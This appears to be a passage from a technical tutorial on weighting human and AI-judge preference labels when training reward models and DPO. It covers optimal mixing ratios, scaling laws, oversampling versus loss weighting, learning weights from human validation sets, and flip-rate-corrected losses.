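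With d = 10, n = 1,000, m = 10,000 and B = 0.02, the bias is small. If it is spread evenly over the ten coordinates, it is about 4.5% of the noise in a single data point. Human data alone have a risk of 0.0100, and AI data alone have a risk of 0.0210. Simple pooling puts 91% of the weight on the AI set and has a risk of 0.0174, so adding the 10,000 AI comparisons makes the estimate worse than using human data alone. The best weight on the AI set is 0.01/0.031, or about 0.32, which lowers the risk to 0.0068.

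To convert a share into a weight on each human comparison, relative to 1 for each AI comparison, use

w = (1 − α)m / (αn)

which gives 21 here. Substituting the formula for α* simplifies this to

w = 1 + mB/d

The best weight does not depend on the number of human comparisons. It grows with the size of the AI set because adding AI labels increases their combined weight under pooling but does not reduce their bias. If the sources also differ in noise, with variances vH and vA, the weight becomes vA/vH + mB/(vH d). The first term corrects for noise and the second corrects for bias. In the example, giving AI labels 1.32 times the variance of human ones would raise the weight only from 21 to 21.3.

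The next table varies the size of the AI set and keeps the other numbers fixed. Using human data alone gives a risk of 0.0100 throughout.

| AI comparisons | Risk, simple pooling | Risk, best weighting | Best AI share | Weight per human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0093 | 0.0092 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0174 | 0.0068 | 0.32 | 21 |
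| 100,000 | 0.0197 | 0.0067 | 0.33 | 201 |

With the best weighting, more AI data always help, though going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons helps very little. With pooling, the risk falls to a minimum of 0.0088 at about 333 AI comparisons, then rises. If B were below 0.005, pooling would keep improving as the AI set grew. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) finds a similar pattern in linear regression, where the best amount of synthetic data can be zero, finite or unlimited, depending on how the information in the new inputs compares with the random and systematic errors in their labels. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) instead concludes that, without weights, the best ratio of synthetic to real data is either zero or infinite. It minimises an upper bound on the error, which probably explains why its conclusion doesn't include the intermediate optimum found in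 this example.

The weight does not have to be exact. In the example, any weight from 12 to 40 gives a risk within 8% of the best, and any weight above 5.5 beats human data alone. A weight of 10, which gives each source half the total loss, gives a risk 14% above the best.

The best weighting beats human data alone, however large B is. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, the classical result that pulling an estimate of several means a carefully chosen distance towards an arbitrary point reduces its expected error. The formula for that distance requires B, which is not known in advance. Jain and colleagues choose α with held-out data from the target population, which amounts to learning the weight from human validation labels.

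### From Gaussian means to trained models

A reward model isn't a Gaussian mean, but Jain and colleagues prove that a similar formula holds approximately for a smooth loss with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, provided the bias or its share is small. Write RH for the excess error of a model trained only on the human data and RA for one trained only on the AI data. The best share is then

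α* = RH / (RH + RA)

In the pooling example, 1,000 human labels favoured A 70% of the time and 9,000 AI labels favoured it 40% of the time. The expected squared error is 0.00021 for the human rate and 0.09 for the judge's, so the best weight for a human label is about 3,900 times that of an AI label, which effectively discards the judge's labels. With ten human labels, 90 AI labels and a judge that favours A 65% of the time, the best ratio is about 2.2. A real dataset contains both kinds of case, so a single weight for each source has to be a compromise.

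For larger models, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law. Let H(n) be the excess error from n human examples alone, S(m) the excess error from m AI examples alone, and S∞ the level at which S(m) stops falling. The excess error of a model trained on both is approximately

α²S∞ + [ α²(S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²H(n)^(1/β) ]^β

The exponent β describes how fast the error falls as human data increase, and when β = 1 the law reduces to the Gaussian formula. To use the law, developers train a few models on different amounts of human data and a few on different amounts of AI data, fit a curve to each set of errors, and find the α that minimises the formula. Only the final run needs to mix the two sources.

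Jain and colleagues tested the law on several tasks, averaging ten runs for each setting. One task was to predict the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 IMDB reviews for training and either Rotten Tomatoes film reviews or 20,000 Goodreads book reviews as surrogate data. With a small neural network and the Rotten Tomatoes data, the best weighting beat either source alone, while the error of the unweighted mixture could rise as the surrogate set grew. In the logistic regression fits, the lowest achievable error on IMDB was 0.101, and training on unlimited surrogate data would add 0.148 to it with Rotten Tomatoes but only 0.101 with Goodreads. By this measure, the book reviews were less biased than film reviews from another site, so apparent similarity between sources is a poor guide to B.

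The image experiment is the closest to using an AI judge, because a model supplied the surrogate labels. The target data were CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images, in ten classes. The surrogate images came from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and were relabelled by a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With surrogate data alone, the excess error would have levelled off at 0.199, with β at about 0.40, but the law still predicted the error of the mixtures well. It also worked for most combinations in a survival analysis with 3,580 female cancer patients as the target group and 3,640 male patients as the surrogate.

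In simulated regressions, surrogate data helped even when their true parameters were at right angles to the target's. The main version of that test used almost no ordinary penalty on large parameters, so the surrogate data may have helped by acting as regularisation, which a larger penalty would have provided just as well.

None of these experiments used preference data. Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic preferences but did not weight the sources. When they spent 95% of the budget on human data, their helpfulness mixture contained about 9,500 human comparisons and 64,000 synthetic ones, so the synthetic data had 87% of the total weight. Weighting each human comparison 6.7 times as heavily as a synthetic one would have balanced the two sources, but none of their runs did this.

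### When human data are plentiful

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reply to Jain and colleagues that weighting cannot fix a mixture containing biased synthetic data once real data are abundant. They analyse the same weighted objective in linear regression. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 parameters, the best share for the synthetic data was close to zero, and any fixed share above zero left an error that more data could not remove.

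The two papers disagree less than this suggests. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 human comparisons, the best AI share is 0.32, and adding AI data cuts the risk by 32%. With 100,000 human comparisons, the best share falls to 0.005 and the risk reduction to 0.5%. The best weighting never hurts, as Jain and colleagues say, but the gain from AI data disappears as human comparisons increase, as Dohmatob and colleagues say. Most preference projects are short of human labels, so they are closer to the case where AI labels help.

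Whether to hold α or the per-comparison weight constant as a dataset grows depends on which set of labels is growing. If a team collects more human labels but keeps α at 0.32, bias leaves an error of at least 0.0021, however many it collects. Keeping the per-comparison weight at 21 avoids this, since the best weight doesn't depend on n. If the AI set grows instead, the weight has to rise with it, and holding α constant is nearly right.

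### Putting the weight into training

The direct method is to multiply each human comparison's loss by w. With w = 21 and the AI losses unchanged, the average weight would rise to 2.8 and the updates would get larger. It is better to divide both weights by that average, which gives 7.45 for human comparisons and 0.35 for AI comparisons.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same variance:

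(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 31,000² / 451,000, or about 2,130, down from 11,000 actual comparisons. The loss is worth accepting here because, compared with pooling, weighting raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0047 but cuts the squared bias from 0.0165 to 0.0021. The small weights that noise alone justifies barely reduce the effective sample size. A weight of 1.15, for example, leaves it at about 10,980.

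The alternative to multiplying losses is oversampling, in which the training program draws human comparisons more often. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) does this for object detection in images, choosing each item in a batch from the synthetic pool with probability α and from the real pool otherwise. This keeps the mix the same whatever the size of the pools. With α at 0.5, results improved steadily as the synthetic pool grew.

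Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that loss weighting and oversampling are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset. With small random batches, the average update is still the same, but individual updates vary more with loss weighting. In the example, a random batch of 16 has a 22% chance of containing no human comparisons, although they should supply 68% of the loss. When one appears, it has a very large effect on the update. If all comparisons have gradients of similar size, the average squared gradient is 5.2 times as large with loss weighting as with oversampling. This ratio is 11,000 divided by the effective sample size. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives the same explanation for why oversampling is more stable than loss weighting in image classification.

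Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation, training a model on 600,000 English–Romanian sentences and 56 million English–Czech ones. Oversampling Romanian reduced the variance of gradient sizes between batches from 2.25 to 0.62 and made the model learn Romanian faster. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. But in a second experiment, with French as the larger language, strong oversampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

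Preference data carry the same risk. At a share of 0.32, training that uses each AI comparison once will use each human comparison 21 times. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences did best after a single pass. One compromise is to split the factor of 21, for example by using each human comparison three times and multiplying its loss by seven.

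To limit overfitting, Li and colleagues propose oversampling small datasets heavily at first, then sampling in proportion to dataset size. In translation, this improved the smallest languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard score, compared with proportional sampling throughout. The method is a poor fit for a biased judge because its second phase simply pools the labels. Translation doesn't have this problem because languages are separate tasks, so extra French data doesn't teach a model wrong answers about Romanian.

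Training in the opposite order avoids that problem. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for music trained first on machine-labelled pairs, for 2,000 steps of 48 pairs each, and then on 6,647 human-labelled examples. This method doesn't require choosing α, but the length and learning rate of the second stage determine how much the judge's labels still influence the model.

### Why the weights can fade

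Whichever method developers use, long training can cancel the effect of the weights, as Byrd and Lipton found with image classifiers. After 1,000 passes over the data, 82% of their 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a typical test image. Models with identical weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights mattered no more than changing the starting point.

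The shape of the loss explains this. At a large margin, −log σ(u) is close to e^(−u), and multiplying it by w gives

w e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log w))

A weight of 21 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 21, or about 3. This shift matters when margins are around 2. But a network that ranks every training pair correctly can keep reducing the loss by enlarging all its margins, and a shift of 3 is negligible once they reach 100.

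In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show formally that if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the weighted logistic loss moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 21 is the same as including 21 copies of it, and copying a point does not change which boundary leaves the widest gap. The effect of oversampling therefore also fades during training.

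The result requires the model to fit every training label. It cannot do that if a person and the judge label the same pair differently, so the weights on such pairs keep their effect however long training lasts. But most pairs have only one label, and a large network can eventually memorise those labels, including the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also propose changing the loss so that at large margins u it falls as a power of 1/u instead of exponentially. With a tail of 1/u, a weight of 21 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 21, whether the margin is 2 or 100. On image data with unbalanced groups, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. For preference data, the drawback is that the new loss is no longer the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so a score difference stops being the log-odds of a preference and the derivation of DPO no longer applies. Stopping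 training early is a simpler way to preserve the effect of the weights.

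## Learning the weights from human validation labels

The best fixed weight depends on how biased the judge is, which developers don't know before training. They can keep some human labels out of training as a human validation set, train a model with each of several weights, and choose the weight whose model best predicts those labels.

### A grid over one ratio

With two sources, only the ratio of their weights matters, so developers can search over a single number w, the weight on a human comparison relative to an AI one. For each candidate value, they train a model from the same starting point and score it on the validation set. The score can be accuracy (the share of comparisons on which the model ranks the preferred response higher) or the average loss −log σ(u). The loss uses more information from each label because it depends on the size of the margin, but a model that ranks responses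 well can still have a poor loss if its margins are too large.

The next table applies a five-point grid to the earlier Gaussian example, which has 1,000 human and 10,000 AI comparisons.

| Weight per human comparison | AI share | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (simple pooling) | 0.91 | 0.0174 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.0130 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0078 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.0069 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0084 |
| Human data only | 0 | 0.0100 |

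The lowest risk in the grid is at 30, only 2% above the risk at the true optimum of 21, so a finer grid would gain almost nothing. A real validation set gives only a noisy estimate of each risk, which could make 10 or 100 look best instead, but both still beat human data alone. Simple pooling and human-only training belong in every grid because either can be best.

The best number of training steps may also change with w, since a large weight on the human labels makes the model memorise them sooner. Scoring several checkpoints from each run accounts for this without extra training.

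### The two-level problem

Gradient methods adjust the weights during training instead of repeating it for each candidate. They start from a problem with two levels. Write L_H and L_A for the average loss on the human and AI training sets, and V for the average loss on the validation set. The outer problem is to choose λ_H and λ_A to minimise

V(θ*(λ))

where the inner problem defines θ*(λ) as the model parameters that minimise

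p_H L_H(θ) + p_A L_A(θ), with p_s = exp(λ_s) / (exp(λ_H) + exp(λ_A))

The last formula is a softmax, so both shares are positive and add up to one. With two sources, p_A is the source share α. The losses can come from a reward model or from DPO.

The cheapest approximation looks only one training step ahead. Write g_H, g_A and g_V for the gradients of the three losses, and γ for the learning rate. After one step, the validation loss is approximately

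V(θ) − γ (p_H g_V·g_H + p_A g_V·g_A)

Its derivative with respect to p_s is −γ a_s, where a_s = g_V·g_s. A source's product a_s is therefore positive when a step on that source's loss also reduces the validation loss. Taking the derivative through the softmax gives

∂V/∂λ_s = −γ p_s (a_s − ā), where ā = p_H a_H + p_A a_A

A source gains share when its product is above the weighted average of the two.

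Suppose both shares are 0.5 and the products are 0.8 for the human set and 0.3 for the AI set. The average is 0.55, so λ_H rises in proportion to 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.55) = 0.125 and λ_A falls by the same amount. If the two step sizes multiply to 1, the new human share is σ(0.25), or 56.2%. With 1,000 human and 10,000 AI comparisons, this raises w from 10 to 12.8. The AI set loses share even though its gradient also helps, because the human gradient helps more.

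Repeating the update would push the human share towards 1 if these products stayed fixed, but they change during training. Early on, the human training and validation sets have similar gradients because they are samples from the same population. Once the model begins to memorise the human training labels, their gradient shrinks, and the AI set's product can overtake the human training set's. A one-step method can therefore capture the main benefit of extra AI labels, which is less overfitting.

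The exact gradient accounts for how the weights change the fully trained model. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, derive it from the implicit function theorem:

∂V/∂p_s = −g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g_s

The gradients are evaluated at the trained optimum, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives more influence to directions in which the loss is flat, because a small change to the gradient in a flat direction moves the optimum a long way.

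Accounting for curvature can reverse the update. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. At the optimum, let g_V be (1, 0.2) and g_H be (1, −0.4). Their plain product is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so an update based on it would increase the human share. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, which means a larger human share would raise the trained model's validation loss. For a model with billions of parameters, the curvature matrix H is far too large to store, let alone invert, so most methods approximate this gradient or avoid it.

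### From image classifiers to language models

Ren, Zeng and colleagues applied the one-step method to image classifiers in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), giving each training example its own weight. At every step, their algorithm computes the dot product of each example's gradient with the validation gradient, sets negative products to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Two sources with products of 0.8 and 0.3 would get weights of 73% and 27%. The algorithm roughly triples training time.

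They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random and 1,000 clean images available. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, or 78.7% with fine-tuning on the clean images. The learned weights reached 86.9%, but random weights followed by the same fine-tuning reached 86.6%. The random weights probably worked as regularisation, so this test is weak evidence that the learned weights identified the bad labels. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, with 61.3% for learned weights and 58.5% for random weights.

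A second test was closer to systematic bias, because every mislabeled image was given the same class. With ten clean images per class, training with the learned weights reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for the best competing method, which used fine-tuning and the true noise rates. When Ren and colleagues cut the clean set to 15 images, accuracy fell by only about 2%, and going beyond 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning on the clean images needed about 1,000 of them to match the accuracy of reweighting. A few labels can therefore be more useful for choosing weights than for training, though human preference labels are much noisier than clean image labels, so 100 of them would be less effective.

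*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) replaced the separate weights with a small network that computes each example's weight from its training loss. As *CMW-Net* (2022) explains, this network can reproduce many hand-designed weighting rules, and a small set of clean, balanced examples determines which one it learns. However, the network gives a human comparison and an AI comparison the same weight if they have the same loss. It would need the label's source as a second input to treat them differently.

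*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analysed how such weights evolve in very wide networks. At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero. They stay there while the loss on the clean validation set falls. Once that loss is small, the validation gradient is too weak to guide the weights, approximation errors dominate, and mislabelled examples can regain some influence. An experiment with handwritten digits showed the same late drift. Freezing the weights when the validation loss stops improving is a sensible precaution.

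Work on language models has mostly gone back to one weight per source. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, avoid second derivatives by training two copies of the model. One copy, θ, minimises the weighted training loss. The other, φ, minimises the validation loss plus c times the weighted training loss, where c is a large constant. The gradient for source s's share is then

c (L_s(φ) − L_s(θ))

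A source's share grows if nudging the model towards the validation labels also reduces that source's loss. When c is large and both copies have converged, φ differs from θ by about −H⁻¹g_V / c. Substituting this into the formula recovers the implicit gradient.

Pan and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They mixed 1,000 good instruction-following examples with 9,000 whose answers they had replaced with a full stop, and the method gave the bad source almost no weight. In another test, the training set was half Chinese and half English, while the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English. The learned shares came close to the validation set's 60:40 split.

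At larger scale, they learned weights for ten sources of mathematical and general training data, then drew 20,000 examples according to those weights. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen-2-7B scored 74.1% with the learned weights and 65.0% with equal ones. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the scores were 87.1% and 78.1%. The learned weights varied a lot between model families but less within one. Data weights learned with Llama-3-8B slightly improved Llama-3-70B's score on a chat benchmark, from 7.85 to 8.05 out of 10.

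Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, address a gap in the theory. A large network can fit its training data equally well with many parameter settings, so "the trained optimum" isn't unique, and these settings can differ in validation loss. Their method, HG-MS, runs several short training branches, keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, and computes the gradient for the weights there. They repeated the two GPT-2 tests.

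| Test | Method | Learned share of the clean or Chinese source | Validation loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad answers | Equal shares | 0.50 | 2.571 | 2.610 |
| Bad answers | ScaleBiO | 0.92 | 2.336 | 2.443 |
| Bad answers | HG-MS | 0.96 | 2.403 | 2.437 |
| Two languages | Equal shares | 0.50 | 2.430 | 2.407 |
| Two languages | ScaleBiO | 0.62 | 2.339 | 2.371 |
| Two languages | HG-MS | 0.51 | 2.323 | 2.298 |

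In the language test, HG-MS ended up with nearly equal shares but had a much lower test loss than equal weighting. A version of HG-MS with only one branch reached a test loss of 2.307, so choosing the best branch explains less than a tenth of that gain. ScaleBiO came closest to the validation set's 60:40 mix but had a higher test loss than both versions of HG-MS, so matching the validation mix does not guarantee the lowest test loss.

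The ranking of methods also varies between experiments. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, Pan and colleagues reported 56.2% for ScaleBiO and 52.5% for LESS, which selects examples by their estimated influence. When Masiha and colleagues ran both, ScaleBiO scored 66.2% and LESS 74.5%, while HG-MS scored 74.9%. Equal weighting scored 53.6% originally and 60.1% in the new experiments. Learned weights beat equal ones in both, but the choice of algorithm may matter less than careful implementation.

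These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning data, but Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, come closer to the present problem by learning dataset weights for a reward model. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and treated each criterion as a separate validation objective. The trained model differed depending on which criterion received 96% of the emphasis, with 1% on each of the others, so no single set of weights was best for every criterion. They compared their method with other two-level methods, so the results don't show whether learned weights beat simply pooling human and AI labels.

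Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, partly return to grid search. Their method changes one weight at a time, measures how the trained parameters change, and combines that change with the validation gradient. With only two sources, there is a single weight to adjust, and comparing the validation losses at two neighbouring grid points gives much the same information.

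### Why a short horizon can mislead

One-step updates increase the weight of whichever source reduces the validation loss fastest at the current step, which may not be the one that leads to the best final model. Das and colleagues give an example that easily applies to a judge with a length bias.

Let θ be the value that a reward model places on length, measured on a scale where people's true preference is 0 and the judge's is 1. The human loss is θ²/2 and the judge's is (θ − 1)²/2. The validation loss is the same as the human loss, so the best human share is 1. Suppose training starts at θ = −10, where the model values length far too little. The validation and human gradients are then both −10, and the judge's is −11. Multiplying each training gradient by the validation gradient gives 100 for the human set and 110 for the judge's, so the judge's share grows.

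The judge's labels produce larger training steps in the right direction because their target lies beyond the correct one. Das and colleagues prove that if training starts with equal shares and far enough from the target, weight updates based on a single training step drive the correct source's share to 0. If the number of training steps per weight update instead grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, the share can get as close to 1 as desired.

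Longer horizons leave fewer weight updates within a fixed training budget. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and a budget of N steps, Das and colleagues find that the best number of steps between updates grows as log N with exact gradients and as √(N log N) with gradients from random batches. For N = 10,000, √(N log N) is about 300, although the theory does not specify the constant that multiplies it. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests updating the weights far less often than at every step.

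Preference training may be especially prone to this error. At the start, when all margins are close to zero, random flips shrink a source's average gradient by a factor of 1 − 2ε. A judge that makes few random errors but has a strong length bias can therefore have a larger gradient than noisier human labels. If people also slightly prefer longer answers, the product of the judge's gradient with the validation gradient will be larger too. The damage from the bias appears only later, when the model favors length more than people do. A check that takes little compute is to fix the learned weights, retrain from the start, and compare the result with runs at a third and three times the learned ratio.

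### What one weight per source cannot do

Even perfectly tuned source weights cannot undo label errors on pairs that only one source has labelled. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show exactly what would be needed. Take one kind of pair, with a share q of the observed labels favouring A. Give labels for A a weight g⁺ and labels for B a weight g⁻. The best margin of A over B is then

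log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

If people truly prefer A with probability p, this margin should be log(p / (1 − p)). The weights therefore have to satisfy

g⁺ / g⁻ = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

In the running example, random flips reduce a true preference of 70% for A to 62%. To restore it, each label for A must count 2.33 / 1.63 = 1.43 times as much as each label for B. On a pair where the true preference is 70% for B, each label for B must count 1.43 times as much instead. One weight per source gives g⁺ = g⁻ on such pairs, so the second term vanishes and the model still learns 62%.

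Qu and colleagues prove that a two-level method that can choose g⁺ and g⁻ freely for every pair recovers the clean optimum. The proof assumes that the validation set covers every pair and gives the true preference rate for each, which would make the AI labels unnecessary. In practice, they train a small network to set the weights from the DPO model's scores for the two responses. The model's current ranking then influences which labels the weights favor, since labels that agree with it can get more weight. This can work well when labels are flipped at random, but it is risky when they have a systematic bias, because once the model has learned the bias, labels that share it will tend to get more weight.

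Their method, PACMR-DPO, also needs no clean human labels. It translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same response for both versions of the prompt. They trained Llama-2-7B on summarisation and dialogue preferences after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. A GPT-5.1 judge then compared the outputs of PACMR-DPO and standard DPO on 800 prompts. On summarisation, PACMR-DPO won about 61% of comparisons at every noise level. On dialogue, it won 65%, 74% and 41% as the noise increased. The judge could declare ties, so even at 40% noise PACMR-DPO won more than twice as often as it lost.

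The learned weights separated correct labels from flipped ones less well as noise increased. For summarisation with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. For dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

Qu and colleagues also trained a version that learned the weights from clean human labels. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate was lower than PACMR-DPO's on both summarisation (53% vs 62%) and dialogue (59% vs 65%). At higher noise levels, the two were within two percentage points of each other, too small a difference to separate them with 800 prompts. It's surprising that clean labels didn't help more, and Qu and colleagues suggest that a small validation set can be unrepresentative even when its labels are correct.

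### Designing the validation set

The validation prompts should be a random sample of the prompts on which the model has to work well, and the annotators should come from the target population, because the method favours sources that resemble the validation set. In Pan and colleagues' language test, neither language had better labels, and the Chinese source gained share only because the validation set contained more Chinese. Similarly, if human annotators labelled everyday chat, the judge labelled code, and the validation set is all chat, the method will favour the human set for its subject matter, and the chosen weight will be a poor measure of whose labels are more accurate.

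All comparisons that share a prompt should go in the same set, either training or validation. Otherwise the model can score well on validation by remembering responses from training. The validation set should exclude AI labels, because they would count the judge's agreement with itself as accuracy.

Random errors in the human labels make good models look worse and differences between models look smaller. If annotators flip 16% of labels, a reward model that matches the true preference on 80% of pairs will score only about 70%, and a true gain of three points will look like two. The ranking of models stays the same on average, so the noise mainly reduces the effective size of the validation set. Labeling 1,500 pairs once is better than labeling 500 pairs three times. By the earlier formula, the single labels are equivalent to about 690 clean labels, compared with about 370 for majority votes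 of three.

At 70% accuracy, 500 comparisons give a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. Most differences between neighbouring grid points will be smaller than this. Comparing two models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 if each model had its own 500 pairs. Confirming a one-point gain at two standard errors would still take about 4,000 comparisons. When several weights are this close, the choice between them hardly matters, and a middle value is safer than one at the edge of the grid.

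Choosing the best of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If five equally good models had independent errors of 2 points each, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. The real figure is smaller because the models share validation pairs, but it grows with the number of settings that developers try. Developers should report results on a human-labeled test set that they have not used for any choice, including when to stop training.

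The more weights a method can adjust, the more easily it can fit quirks of the validation set, so the risk is much greater with a separate weight for every example than with a single ratio. In Masiha and colleagues' test with bad answers, ScaleBiO had the lowest validation loss but not the lowest test loss, which may be a mild case of such overfitting.

After using validation labels to choose w, a team can add them to the training set. Suppose it has 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI comparisons, holds out 500 of the human labels, and finds that w = 30 works best. It can then retrain on all 1,000 human labels and the AI comparisons. As explained earlier, it should keep w at 30 and let the AI share fall, here from 0.40 to 0.25.

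### When a grid is enough

For one human source and one AI judge, a grid search over the weight is usually better than learning it. Five ordinary training runs take more compute than one weight-learning run that uses three times the compute of an ordinary run, but they can run in parallel, need no special code and have no short-horizon bias. Comparing them also shows how much the weight matters, which a single learned value doesn't. If five full runs would take too much compute, a smaller model from the same family can be used to narrow the range first, since Pan and colleagues found that learned weights varied less within a family than between families.

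The number of runs grows quickly with the number of sources. Trying five values per ratio takes 25 runs for three sources and about two million for ten. A team with several judges, or with separate weights for chat, code and medicine, would therefore need to use a gradient method or group its sources until only one or two ratios remain.

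## Losses that allow for a different error rate in each source

Some losses that include a separate flip rate for each source can recover a 70% preference that random flips have reduced to 62%, which weighting the sources cannot do. Developers can choose among three losses that include this rate. The three have similar formulas, but two correct for random flips and the third shrinks preferences further toward 50%.

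### Three ways to use a flip rate

Write l(u) = −log σ(u) for the plain loss. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin, and since σ(−u) = e^(−u) σ(u), the loss on the swapped comparison is

l(−u) = l(u) + u

Label smoothing trains towards a target of 1 − ε for the observed label and ε for its reverse:

(1 − ε) l(u) + ε l(−u) = l(u) + εu

Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO.

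The unbiased loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) l(u) − ε l(−u)] / (1 − 2ε) = l(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the plain loss on the true label. If the true label has margin u, the observed label matches it with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε. When we average the corrected loss over both cases, the l(−u) terms cancel, and the coefficients of l(u) add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.

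Forward correction changes the prediction instead. The model still scores the responses as if labels were clean, but the loss compares the label with the probability of seeing it after flips:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)] = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)]

This is the negative log-likelihood of the flip model described earlier, with η = 1 − ε. All three losses work for both reward models and DPO, because only the score inside the margin differs. In a mixed dataset, ε becomes εH for human comparisons and εA for AI comparisons.

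### What each loss learns

For one kind of pair, q is the share of observed labels that favour A. A flexible model learns the preference rate at which the derivative of the average loss is zero.

| Loss | Learned preference for A | With a true rate of 90% and ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | q | 74% |
| Smoothed | ε + (1 − 2ε)q | 64.4% |
| Unbiased | (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) | 90% |
| Forward | (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) | 90% |

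Flips reduce the true 90% to an observed 74%. Smoothing then applies the same shrinkage again, as if someone had flipped another fifth of the labels. It regularises the model by keeping its scores close together, but it does not undo the flips.

Smoothing gives a sensible target for a pair unlike any other in the dataset. If both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand and a source with a flip rate of 0.2 picks A, the probability that A is better is 80%. But a reward model learns from many similar pairs, and smoothing discounts each label as though it were the only one, even though the labels together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

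Chowdhury and colleagues also object to forward correction, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. The values do differ, but the minimum is still in the right place. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) explain that forward correction is the exact likelihood for a known flip rate, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on it, and robust DPO is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss. Minimising that upper bound gives a different answer from minimising the forward-corrected loss.

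### Why each source needs its own rate

For a single source, these corrections change the size of the learned preferences but not their direction. If q is above one half, a model trained with any loss in the table ranks A first. The flip rates matter more when one model learns from two sources with different rates.

Suppose people flip 10% of labels and the judge flips 30%, and that people label one kind of pair and the judge another. For both kinds, the better response is truly preferred 90% of the time. The human labels will then favour the better response 82% of the time and the judge's labels 66%. The plain loss turns these rates into score differences of 1.52 and 0.66, so the same improvement raises the reward less than half as much where the judge did the labelling.

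Using the average rate of 0.2 for both sources leaves the judge's figure too low, at 77%, and pushes the human figure to 103%. No score difference corresponds to a probability above 100%, so the scores on those pairs would grow without limit. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, both sources give 90%. If both label the same kind of pair, their corrected optima coincide, and changing the source weights affects only how noisy the estimate is. (All this assumes purely random errors. A noise-corrected loss exaggerates a systematic bias.)

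### How strongly each comparison pulls on the model

The size of an update depends on the slope of the loss. The next table gives the upward pull on the margin at ε = 0.2. A negative number means training reduces the margin.

| Margin u | Plain | Smoothed | Unbiased | Forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
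| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

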